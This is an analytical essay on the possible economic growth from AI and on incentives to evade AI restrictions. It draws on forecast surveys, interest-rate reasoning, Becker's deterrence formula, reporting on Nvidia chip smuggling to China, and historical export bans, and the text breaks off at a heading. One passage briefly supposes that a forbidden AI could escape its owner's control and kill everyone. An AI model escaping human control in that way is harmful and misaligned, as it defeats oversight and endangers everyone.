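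The respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** It surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory.

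An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms didn't have to be using it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast for average annual growth in US output, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid AI progress.

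| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The first column is close to the recent average of 2.4 percent but higher than most official and private forecasts, eight of which lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

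The forecasts rise little when people assume rapid progress. In several of the models described earlier, machines that could do most human work would bring growth of 18 percent or more, yet the median economist expects 3.5 percent, even 15 years or more after such machines exist. The price of AI could explain the low figure before 2030, because the rapid scenario requires AI only to match human costs, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's model an AI worker that costs 150,000 dollars brings growth of just 6 percent before subtracting wear and tear. By the late 2040s, computing should be far cheaper, so price can't explain the long-run forecast.

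Karger and his co-authors calculate that rapid AI progress would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, making between a tenth and a fifth of tasks nearly free would produce the same gain. The economists' figures therefore imply that, 20 years after AI becomes able to do most work, either firms will have handed only a small part of it to AI or something else will have cancelled most of the benefit.

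The economists most often cited slow adoption as a limit on growth, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth down. Some thought that unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce output if AI progressed rapidly. These are sensible reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect slow growth in the 2040s. Unlike electric motors, AI that can run a laboratory or manage a project could also help firms to adopt it.

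The median forecasts don't show how much uncertainty there is. The economists' combined forecasts for 2045 to 2049 give a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent if AI progress is rapid. The researchers cut off the combined distributions at 10 percent, but some of the AI experts expected growth far above that, so the survey can't give a reliable probability of explosive growth. The researchers also found that respondents disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better evidence about AI's abilities may therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

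A comparison with the Anthropic paper supports this. In August 2026, Korinek and his co-authors surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every question through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year before 2030, more than twice what the public predicted when Karger and his co-authors asked about growth directly. Part of the gap exists because one figure is for a single year and the other is a five-year average. But if the model is right, people's beliefs about AI also seem to imply faster growth than they expect.

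The contribution the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects from AI is small compared with the gap between its growth forecast and the White House's. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects growth of 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent a year after that. CBO expects AI to make output 1 percent larger in 2036 than it would be without AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as worth several hundred billion dollars. That adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.0 percent a year over roughly the same period, which is 1.2 points above CBO's 1.8 percent and a difference about twelve times as large as AI's expected contribution.

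### What the statistics show so far

National statistics show no sign of a boom yet. CBO estimates that the US economy grew 1.9 percent during 2025. Karger and his co-authors give a five-year average of 1.0 percent a year for total factor productivity growth, no higher than Korinek and his co-authors assume without AI.

This is weak evidence against large gains later. If AI was doing 1.4 percent of tasks by mid-2026, and doing them a third to a half better, it had raised productivity by only about 0.3 percent. Spread over two years, a gain that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations and revisions to the data. Korinek's three scenarios also differ by only a few tenths of a percent of output up to mid-2026, and they diverge mostly after 2027. He told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly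 the technology was spreading.

Adoption figures are also easy to misread. In a US Census Bureau survey in late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. But the survey counts a firm as a user even if just two marketing employees draft emails with a chatbot. Korinek and his co-authors therefore assume that people used AI for only about 10 percent of the work it could help with.

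Spending on AI is also easy to mistake for gains from using it. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output straight away, even if nobody ever finds a use for the computers. Suppose American companies spend 300 billion dollars on data centres this year, up from 150 billion last year, and import a third of what they buy. The increase adds about 100 billion dollars to output, or a third of a percentage point in a 30-trillion-dollar economy. If the economy grew by 2 percent, that would be a sixth of its growth. If companies spent 300 billion again the following year, data centres would add nothing to growth, because spending hadn't risen. If spending instead fell back to 150 billion, it would subtract a third of a point.

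Gains from using AI appear as higher output per hour in the firms that buy it, such as insurers and hospitals, and they remain after construction slows. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) mostly provides evidence about spending. It finds that demand for AI is lifting growth in countries that supply the technology, which would happen even if the buyers never became more productive. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that investment could fall if investors came to expect lower profits from AI, even if the productivity gains were real, because competition might pass those gains on to customers. Growth could therefore slow for a time while AI was becoming more useful.

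### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another way to find out what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people expected this, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would rise. Economists write the relationship as

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $\theta$ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a rising path. Common values for $\theta$ are 1 and 2. With a value of 1, each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate.

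Another weakness of the extreme scenario is that the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Under the formula, if consumption grew as fast as output, the return would have to reach about 20 percent with $\theta$ at 1, and about 33 percent with $\theta$ at 2. At a lower return, people would want to borrow and spend, but the scenario depends on enormous saving. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out this link between consumption growth and the return, and that including it could raise the return substantially.

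US government borrowing costs don't reflect an expectation of such growth. Early in 2026, the journalists Lawder and Cowan reported, CBO projected that ten-year government bonds would yield 4.3 percent in 2027, about the same as at the time or slightly higher. If inflation averages 2 percent, lenders will earn a little over 2 percent a year after inflation. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 15 percent in three years and stay there, they would expect it to average 11 percent over the ten years. With $\theta$ at 1, the yield would then have to be about 9 percentage points higher, or more than 13 percent.

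If investors give this only a 50 percent chance, the same calculation gives an increase in yields of about 3.5 percentage points. At a 10 percent chance, the increase is only 0.6 points. Government deficits, inflation and central bank policy easily move yields by that much, so nobody could pick out such a small effect. Interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider very rapid growth likely within ten years, but they can't show whether investors give it a 10 percent chance or none.

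Interest rates also don't show that investors are right. Few people trade bonds on their views about automation, and some who expect a boom also expect to lose their jobs in it, which gives them a reason to save more and would keep rates low. People who fear a catastrophe have less reason to save, because they doubt they will be alive to spend the money, and this would push rates up. A sharp rise in long-term rates could therefore mean that investors expect great wealth from AI, great danger from it, or just more government borrowing.

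## How strong would the incentive to evade restrictions be?

If Acemoglu's estimate is right, a country that gave up AI for ten years would lose very little, but if AI could bring growth of 15 or 30 percent a year, it would lose most of the income it might have had by the end of the decade. The temptation to break a rule therefore varies widely depending on which estimate is right. It also depends on how much of the gain a violator could keep and on the likely punishment.

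### What a country gives up by waiting

The table compares a country that uses AI freely with a rival of the same initial size that abstains and grows at 2 percent a year. The last two columns show what the first country would lose by starting its boom a year late. All the figures are illustrative and assume an economy of 30 trillion dollars and the growth rates in the earlier sections.

| Growth with AI | Output after ten years, compared with the rival's | Later output if the boom starts a year late | Total lost over ten years by starting late |
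|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% (Acemoglu's productivity gain) | 0.7% higher | 0.07% lower | 0.2 trillion dollars |
| 5% | 34% higher | 3% lower | 11 trillion dollars |
| 15% | 3.3 times | 11% lower | 79 trillion dollars |
| 30% | 11 times | 22% lower | about 360 trillion dollars |

In the first row, a year's delay costs about three days of current output, spread over a decade. At 15 percent growth, the same delay costs more than two and a half years of current output.

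The late starter stays 11 or 22 percent behind only while the boom lasts. If the boom ends because AI has automated everything it can, the late starter catches up a year later. A government might still fear what a rival could do with a temporary lead. Erdil and Besiroglu think the incentive to adopt AI is more like the incentive to acquire nuclear weapons than the incentive to use nuclear power, because AI could bring overwhelming military advantage as well as income.

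The table shows the gain from dropping a restriction openly. Breaking it in secret would bring much less, because any extra growth would have to be small enough to hide. An economy growing by 15 percent a year needs new power stations, factories and imports that other countries would notice. If a government could conceal only half a percentage point of extra growth a year, its output after ten years would be 5 percent higher than its rival's, instead of 3.3 or 11 times as high. Very high growth rates therefore mostly increase the incentive to leave an agreement or never join one. Secret AI for weapons or espionage is an exception, since it could be valuable to a government without showing up in national output.

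### When does breaking a rule pay?

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people decide whether to break a law much as they make other economic choices, by comparing what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. Let $G$ be the gain that an evader keeps if nobody catches it, $F$ the penalty, and $p$ the chance that the authorities catch it. If an evader that they catch loses the gain as well as paying the penalty, the average result of breaking the rule is

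$$(1-p)\,G - p\,F$$

and evasion doesn't pay if

$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+F}$$

If the penalty equals the gain, the authorities have to catch half of all violators, but if it is nine times the gain, they need to catch only one in ten. Because heavier penalties can make up for less detection, and inspectors cost more than fines do, Becker's model favours few inspections and very high fines.

The European Union's AI Act sets fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose AI models. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, the maximum is 1.5 billion. The next table applies the formula to that company.

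| Gain from breaking the rule | Share of turnover | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million euros | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 500 million euros | 1% | 25% |
| 1.5 billion euros | 3% | 50% |
| 5 billion euros | 10% | 77% |
| 15 billion euros | 30% | 91% |

A fine of this size should easily deter a company from skipping a safety report to save 5 million euros. It would do much less to deter a company that expects a forbidden model to bring in profits worth a tenth of its turnover. The fine is also based on one year's turnover, while the profits might continue for several years.

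The formula assumes that the authorities can take away the violator's gain, which may be too optimistic. If customers have already switched to the violator's product, it may keep most of what it earned. Evasion then pays whenever $G$ is larger than $pF$, so a gain of more than 1.5 billion euros would outweigh the maximum fine even if detection were certain. A regulator that can order the product off the market has a much stronger deterrent than the fine alone.

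Rapid growth also makes slow punishment less effective. If a company can earn 30 percent a year by investing its money, a fixed fine that it pays three years after the violation costs it less than half as much as one it pays immediately, and courts often take longer than three years.

Many companies obey laws they could profitably break, because their managers think they should or worry about the company's reputation. Others break laws even when doing so is likely to lose them money, because they underestimate the chance of detection. The formula is better for showing how the temptation changes as the gain grows than for predicting what a particular company will do.

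### Why fines stop working as the gain grows

A company with assets worth $W$ can't pay a fine larger than $W$, whatever the law allows, so deterring a violation that would gain it $G$ requires a chance of detection of at least $G/(G+W)$. For a company worth 1 billion dollars, a possible gain of 100 million requires a 9 percent chance of detection, a gain of 1 billion requires 50 percent, and a gain of 10 billion requires 91 percent. Raising the maximum fine above 1 billion dollars adds no deterrence, so Becker's cheap combination of rare inspections and heavy fines no longer works. The authorities have to detect more violations or reduce what violators can gain.

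Growth doesn't weaken fines for every company. If a company's assets and its possible gain from a violation both grow tenfold, the chance of detection needed to deter it stays the same. Fines deter least when a violator could gain far more than it owns, as with a new company or one close to bankruptcy. Investors in such a company can lose only what they put in, but they share in any profit.

The threat of prison helps deter evasion because even people with no money to pay a fine can lose years of freedom. But a sentence can't last longer than a person's life, and a government can imprison only people it can arrest.

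### How much of the gain would an evader keep?

The gains for a whole country include benefits to customers, workers and other firms. A company that breaks a rule gets only part of these gains, and it has costs that a lawful company doesn't.

The next table shows how secrecy and expensive chips could reduce its profit. The first row uses the digital-worker model's figures for the first AI workers, which don't exist yet. The other rows add invented obstacles to show how they combine.

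| Situation of the evader | Hardware per AI worker | Work it can sell in a year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 15,000 dollars | 78,000 dollars | 10 weeks |
| Chips cost four times as much | 60,000 dollars | 78,000 dollars | 9 months |
| Secrecy lets it sell only a tenth of the work | 15,000 dollars | 7,800 dollars | almost 2 years |
| Both | 60,000 dollars | 7,800 dollars | almost 8 years |

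Over a chip's three-year life, an evader would still make some profit if it were hard only to get chips or only to sell what they produce, but would take a large loss if both were hard. A rule can therefore deter people without making evasion impossible, provided it interferes with both.

Competition usually passes such gains on to customers, but it gives the authorities less help in deterring evasion. If everyone else obeys the rule, a lone violator has no competitors and can charge a high price. Competition reduces an evader's profit most when many others are evading too, and by then the rule is already failing.

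A whole country that could buy AI hardware only at inflated prices would also grow more slowly. In the digital-worker model, paying four times the normal price for AI workers reduces growth from 30 percent to a still very fast 11 percent a year, before subtracting wear and tear. But the formula assumes the country can buy as many chips as it wants at that price, and an illegal market probably couldn't supply enough for a national boom.

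Exclusion from trade could be a heavier penalty. Suppose, again for illustration, that sanctions cut a country's output by 10 percent once. AI would take about 150 years to make up the loss with Acemoglu's gain, between three and four years if it raised growth from 2 to 5 percent, and less than a year if it raised growth to 15 percent. Sanctions that would easily deter a country in the first case might seem worth accepting in the last. They would deter more if they also cut the country off from chips, because that would reduce its growth rate.

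Companies may be able to avoid restrictions legally by moving activities abroad. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models a company's choice between complying with a rule, leaving the market and evading the rule, which they define as moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still trying to serve customers in the first country. Moving is difficult for a company with large physical assets, which a government can seize, and much easier for a digital service. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and people in Europe could still use the service.

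A data centre is large, expensive and slow to build, but a trained model is a file, and its owner can sell access to it from another country. According to Lancieri and colleagues, the host country may welcome the company because the country gets some of the profit through jobs and exports. They describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, which led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to offer similar terms. If AI brought very rapid growth, countries would have more reason to compete for AI companies in this way. But Lancieri and colleagues also find that companies rarely move to escape a new rule, partly because they expect governments to extend the rule to activities abroad.

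### Could the danger itself deter evasion?

These calculations assume that the forbidden AI does what its owner wants. If a government or company believes the AI might instead escape control and kill everyone, including its owner, that risk discourages evasion as a penalty would, even if the evader is sure of never getting caught. Becker's formula still applies, with the chance of disaster in place of the chance of detection. If the gain is worth a tenth as much as everything the evader stands to lose, a 9 percent chance of disaster is enough to make evasion unattractive, and if the gain is worth a hundredth as much, a 1 percent chance is enough.

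This is a serious argument against assuming that larger economic gains must make a rule unenforceable. But it depends on the possible evaders believing in the danger, and they are likely to disagree about it. If 20 companies could each build a forbidden system and their estimates of the risk differ, the company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and it may well have underestimated the risk.

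Someone who expects others to build the system anyway also has less reason to hold back. Suppose a company thinks there is already a 10 percent chance that somebody else causes a disaster, and that its own project would raise this to 11 percent. By holding back, the company would give up all of the profit but avoid only one percentage point of risk. Better evidence could change these beliefs. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that large and visible failures of AI systems might scare people into acting, and such failures would presumably also make forbidden systems less tempting to build.

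### What buyers pay for forbidden chips

The best current evidence on evasion comes from American controls on AI chips. The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese buyers have been willing to pay far more than the American price.

The table covers one product, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The first two rows come from Financial Times reporting that Thubron summarises in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The South China Morning Post got the figures in the third row from three Chinese resellers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which also dates the price in the first row to late 2025. The prices in the last row come from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for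 sale in China* (2026).

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.59 million dollars | about 0.4 million | 1.5 |
| June 2026 | 1.1 million dollars | about 0.4 million | 2.8 |
| November 2026, resellers | 3 million dollars | 0.77 to 1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 |
| November 2026, advertised | 3 to 3.4 million dollars | 0.5 to 0.6 million | 5 to 6 |

The size of the latest premium is uncertain because the sources disagree about the American price. The advertised prices may also be unreliable. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that nobody could independently verify the listings, and that people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers. The price increase is easier to trust, since the price in yuan has risen more than fivefold in about a year.

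Buyers are paying this much even though AI has hardly affected national growth so far. At American rental rates in November, 3 million dollars would rent a similar server continuously for six years, probably longer than the chips will last. Buyers in China also get no service or support from Nvidia. Older chips have become more expensive too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of servers with five-year-old A100 chips tripled, to as much as 82,000 dollars.

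The premium also shows that the controls work to some extent. If smugglers could bring in chips easily, competition among them would push the Chinese price down towards the American one. Stricter enforcement makes chips scarcer and raises the price, which increases the reward for each shipment that still gets through.

Becker's formula shows how quickly that reward has grown. Suppose a smuggler loses the server if the authorities intercept it but faces no other penalties or costs. At late-2025 prices, the authorities would have had to intercept about a third of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. By June 2026 that share had risen to almost two thirds, and in November it was between 60 and 83 percent, depending on which American price is right. The true figures are lower because smugglers have other costs and share the money with middlemen, but seizing goods without further penalties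 is unlikely to be enough.

### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and about 3 percent of the world's.

The estimate combines evidence about how smuggled chips are obtained and how they are sold. Court documents and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared from lawful supply chains. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. A second calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, gives about 700,000. The two methods aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips appear in both,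 but their rough agreement makes it unlikely that the trade is trivial.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, although countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons.

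Smuggling grew about threefold between 2024 and 2025, from a median estimate of 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. This was partly because the United States began to require licences in April 2025 for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. The new requirement gave Chinese companies more reason to buy illegally. Restrictions may produce much less evasion if they leave a useful legal alternative.

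### Are the penalties large enough?

In the largest American case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The contractor pleaded guilty in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors didn't charge the company.

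Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips have sold for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that held for all the servers in this case, the sellers and middlemen together would have gained $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power is eventually discovered, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. The chance of punishment must be lower, since many discoveries never lead to a conviction. But even with a 25 percent chance, penalties would have to be three times the gain, or $3.75 billion to $7.5 billion, to deter smuggling. Very few people could pay that much, which limits how well fines can deter individuals.

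Prosecutors rely on prison instead. In October 2026, they charged the owner of a small California computer company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, and he could receive up to 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Actual sentences can be far shorter. In June, a California court sentenced a man to one year and one day (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One trader claimed in November that people in the business were earning about $15 million a month. If that is roughly true, a year in prison may not deter many of them.

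Buyers have less to fear than sellers. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips isn't illegal within China, so American authorities can't count on Chinese police to help. If both governments supported an international agreement, buyers might also face punishment at home, which would make evasion riskier. In this respect, the present controls are harder to enforce than a shared restriction would be. But the incentive to evade them is also weaker, because today's chips are worth much less than they would be if AI could do most human work.

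In November 2026, the United States turned to penalties that depend less on catching individual smugglers. A new rule restricts the use of data centres in other countries to serve Chinese companies, and requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The official reason for adding the five countries is the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, and that foreign companies that take part could lose access to American technology. Losing that access would hurt a large data-centre operator much more than a fine would, but a broker with no other business has very little to lose.

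Freedom Bunker reports that within two weeks chips were scarcer in China and more plentiful elsewhere, because data-centre operators in Southeast Asia were selling theirs. American chip rental prices fell by 7 percent from October. Both changes in supply widen the price gap that makes smuggling profitable.

A country that enforces a restriction also gives up income, and it can recover that income legally by relaxing the rule. The American government loosened its own rules in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that, on the same day, the Justice Department said it had exposed a ring smuggling Nvidia's chips into China. Under a separate deal, Nvidia and its competitor AMD pay the government a share of certain sales to China.

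## What happened when valuable technologies were restricted before?

Governments have tried to keep valuable technologies to themselves for centuries. *Industrial policy on the frontier* (Kelly and O'Rourke, 2023), a study of government policy during the first two industrial revolutions, reports that late medieval Venice threatened its glassblowers with death if they practised their craft abroad. More recent restrictions have mostly lasted where breaking them brought little income, or where people had a good substitute for what was forbidden.

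The table compares six cases, and its entries are rough judgements. "Geoengineering" here means cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

| Restriction | Gain forgone | Who could break it | Visibility of a violation | Substitutes | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machines and skilled workers | Large, but spread over decades | Thousands of workers, merchants and machine makers | Low | Foreign-built machines, after some years | Leaked throughout; repealed in 1824 and 1843 |
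| Nuclear weapons | Military power, but no income | A few dozen governments | High for tests, lower for secret plants | An ally's protection | Since 1968, with several exceptions |
| Nuclear power in the US | Probably under 1% of output | Electricity companies | Very high | Coal and gas | About 45 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small | Chemical makers in many countries | High, but with a delay | New refrigerants and propellants | Since 1989, with one large breach |
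| Human cloning | Almost none for a country | Many laboratories | Low until somebody announces a birth | Other fertility treatment | Since the late 1990s |
| Geoengineering | Possibly very large, but shared by the whole world | Many governments | High at full scale | Cutting emissions | No large-scale use so far |

### What Britain banned

Britain's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution at home is the nearest precedent for restricting a technology that could multiply output. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten main laws that Parliament passed on the subject between 1695 and 1799. The earliest covered stocking frames, knitting machines with more than 2,000 parts. In 1719, according to Kelly and O'Rourke, Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating. In 1781 it banned the export of all textile machinery, including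 models and plans, and in 1785 it added metalworking equipment.

The penalties looked severe. In Ireland, from 1785, anyone who recruited textile workers for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Whoever brought the case was offered half the money forfeited, according to The Gazette, which prints official notices. According to another notice in The Gazette, a ship's captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools faced a £100 fine, and a customs officer who let them through faced the same fine and lost his post.

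### How machines and workers got out

Customs officers rarely caught anyone. Kelly and O'Rourke explain that machine parts were easy to hide or pass off as legal goods, that some officers took bribes, and that a skilled worker without his tools looked like any other passenger. Merchants could insure themselves against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's later research.

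Foreigners also paid well for the workers and machines that Britain was trying to keep. Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that French manufacturers and their agents visited English workshops and offered high wages, and that some employers in France sent workers home to fetch the latest machines. In 1788 the state of Pennsylvania awarded John Hague £100 for a cotton-carding machine. Jeremy recounts that Samuel Slater read about the award in a newspaper in Derbyshire and decided to leave for America, where he helped found the cotton-spinning industry.

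William Gladstone, the minister responsible as President of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons that smuggling had once made foreign buyers pay 50 percent more for machinery than British manufacturers did, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. At that premium, a smuggler who paid the British price plus 10 percent for carriage could lose about a quarter of his machines to customs and still break even. Seizures often cost him much less than a whole machine, because officers usually found only some of the parts. These were useless to anyone else, so the owners could buy them back cheaply and export them after all. Chinese buyers of restricted AI servers paid a premium similar to Gladstone's figure in late 2025.

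### Why Parliament gave up

From 1824 Parliament let skilled workers emigrate but still banned the export of many machines, though the Board of Trade could license exceptions. The rules were hard to defend. Toolmakers could legally export the tools that foreigners needed to build the banned machines, and Gladstone complained that the law covered old, clumsy machines but not new, valuable ones. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), a study based on the Board of Trade's records, finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity. By 1843, according to a House of Lords speech recorded in Hansard, Treasury orders already allowed the export of most of the machines on the prohibited list.

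When Gladstone proposed repeal that August, he argued that the ban hardly harmed foreigners. Machines built abroad cost 20 to 30 percent more than British ones. If Parliament lifted the ban, foreign buyers would still pay for transport and import duty, so they would save only 5 to 10 percent. Supporters of the ban had themselves estimated that machinery cost no more than 5 percent of the value of the finished goods. The ban therefore raised a foreign manufacturer's costs by at most half a percent.

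The ban on exporting machinery cost British machine makers much more. Belgian firms had exported machinery worth an average of £146,000 a year over the previous five years, and a group of British makers told Gladstone that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 in orders. An earlier speaker, in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, had complained that the ban also drove skilled machine builders to emigrate, because they could not fill foreign orders from home.

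Gladstone was defending his own bill, so he had reason to make the existing law look impossible to enforce. Charles Hindley, who represented the cotton town of Ashton, replied that the government could stop the exports if it wanted to, but that it would have to make manufacturers list every machine they built instead of relying on customs officers at the ports. He said that workmen and neighbours always knew when an order was going abroad. Parliament repealed the ban without trying this. Nobody knew how much machinery was being smuggled out. One member put the past year's legal exports at £500,000 and guessed that smugglers had taken out twice as much.

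### Did the ban slow anyone down?

Erdil and Besiroglu, citing Jeremy's 1977 article, conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technology. The ban didn't preserve a monopoly. According to Macmillan's textbook *A History of Western Society*, the Lancashire carpenter William Cockerill and his sons began building cotton-spinning equipment in French-occupied Belgium in 1799, and one son opened a large industrial works in Liège in 1817.

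But nobody has measured how fast the machines would have spread without the ban, so the evidence doesn't establish that it "failed to slow" them. Some evidence suggests a delay. In 1783 a spinning mule, one of the most advanced machines of the time, reached Philadelphia, where a local mechanic tried and failed to assemble it. In 1790 another Philadelphian applied for an American patent on a spinning frame based on one that Richard Arkwright had patented in England 21 years earlier. Jeremy attributes the timing of such transfers to markets and technical difficulties as well as the law, so the ban can explain only part of the lag.

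Much of the delay probably came from a shortage of people who understood the machines. London engineers told Parliament in the 1820s that the French could copy a machine from drawings alone, while manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said they needed a full-size example. The Manchester engineer William Fairbairn said that the French had obtained English machines but couldn't get them working. If he was right, keeping skilled workers at home mattered more than blocking machine exports, but Parliament dropped the restriction on workers first.

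Britain's ban on exporting machinery eventually helped the foreign competitors it was meant to hold back, by protecting them from British machine makers. Gladstone reported that machine makers in Zurich had stopped producing cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules, because they could no longer compete with Lancashire.

British machines offered other countries a smaller gain in any one year than models of explosive growth imply AI would. Industrial technology eventually made many countries more than ten times richer, but it took many decades. A country that got spinning machines ten years late lost far less than a country would lose by missing ten years of 30 percent growth. The smaller gain was still enough to support a smuggling trade with its own insurance.

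### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sixty years later, only nine had them. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk magazine that few experts expected this, and that most forecasts between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable.

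Kennedy relied on a secret study that named eight countries as likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built them, though South Africa later dismantled its six. Australia, Japan, West Germany and Sweden did not. All but Sweden were under American military protection, which gave them much of the security a bomb would have provided.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had tested them promised not to share the technology. Robichaud thinks the treaty was more of a signal than a barrier at first, because France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes did not join. It became stronger after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under international inspection,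 the superpowers pressured their allies, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made a secret programme riskier. The CIA had listed ten more countries that might follow India, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because a government that doesn't want the bomb loses nothing by signing it. Robichaud believes that most countries weighed the pros and cons and decided against building the bomb, and that a shared norm may have mattered more than any formal control. The controls had serious gaps. Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991, and he thinks a careful, patient cheater would probably succeed.

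Restraint was much weaker among countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. A pause in AI development would have to restrain the leading countries, so the American and Soviet record is more relevant than that of Sweden or Australia.

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 56 percent of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Of the reactors that American companies began after 1978, none was finished until 2023. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, attributes the shortfall to safety regulation that grew steadily stricter until new plants were no longer worth building. Slower growth in electricity demand also led companies to cancel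 orders, so regulation probably wasn't the only cause.

The United States gave up something valuable by restricting nuclear power, but the loss was small compared with the whole economy. Americans spend roughly 2 percent of national output on electricity. If nuclear power had supplied the missing 36 percent of that electricity at half the price, the direct saving would have been about 0.4 percent of output, too little for most voters to notice. Coal and gas met the demand instead.

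American regulation didn't stop nuclear power in other countries whose governments wanted it. France, for example, came to generate about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. But AI Impacts points out that even countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970, which suggests that the American slowdown held back research everywhere.

The case of nuclear power shows that a democracy can hold back a useful technology for decades without becoming a police state. It offers hardly any evidence about evasion, because nobody can hide a commercial reactor, and an electricity company that built one illegally couldn't sell the power.

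### Ozone-depleting chemicals

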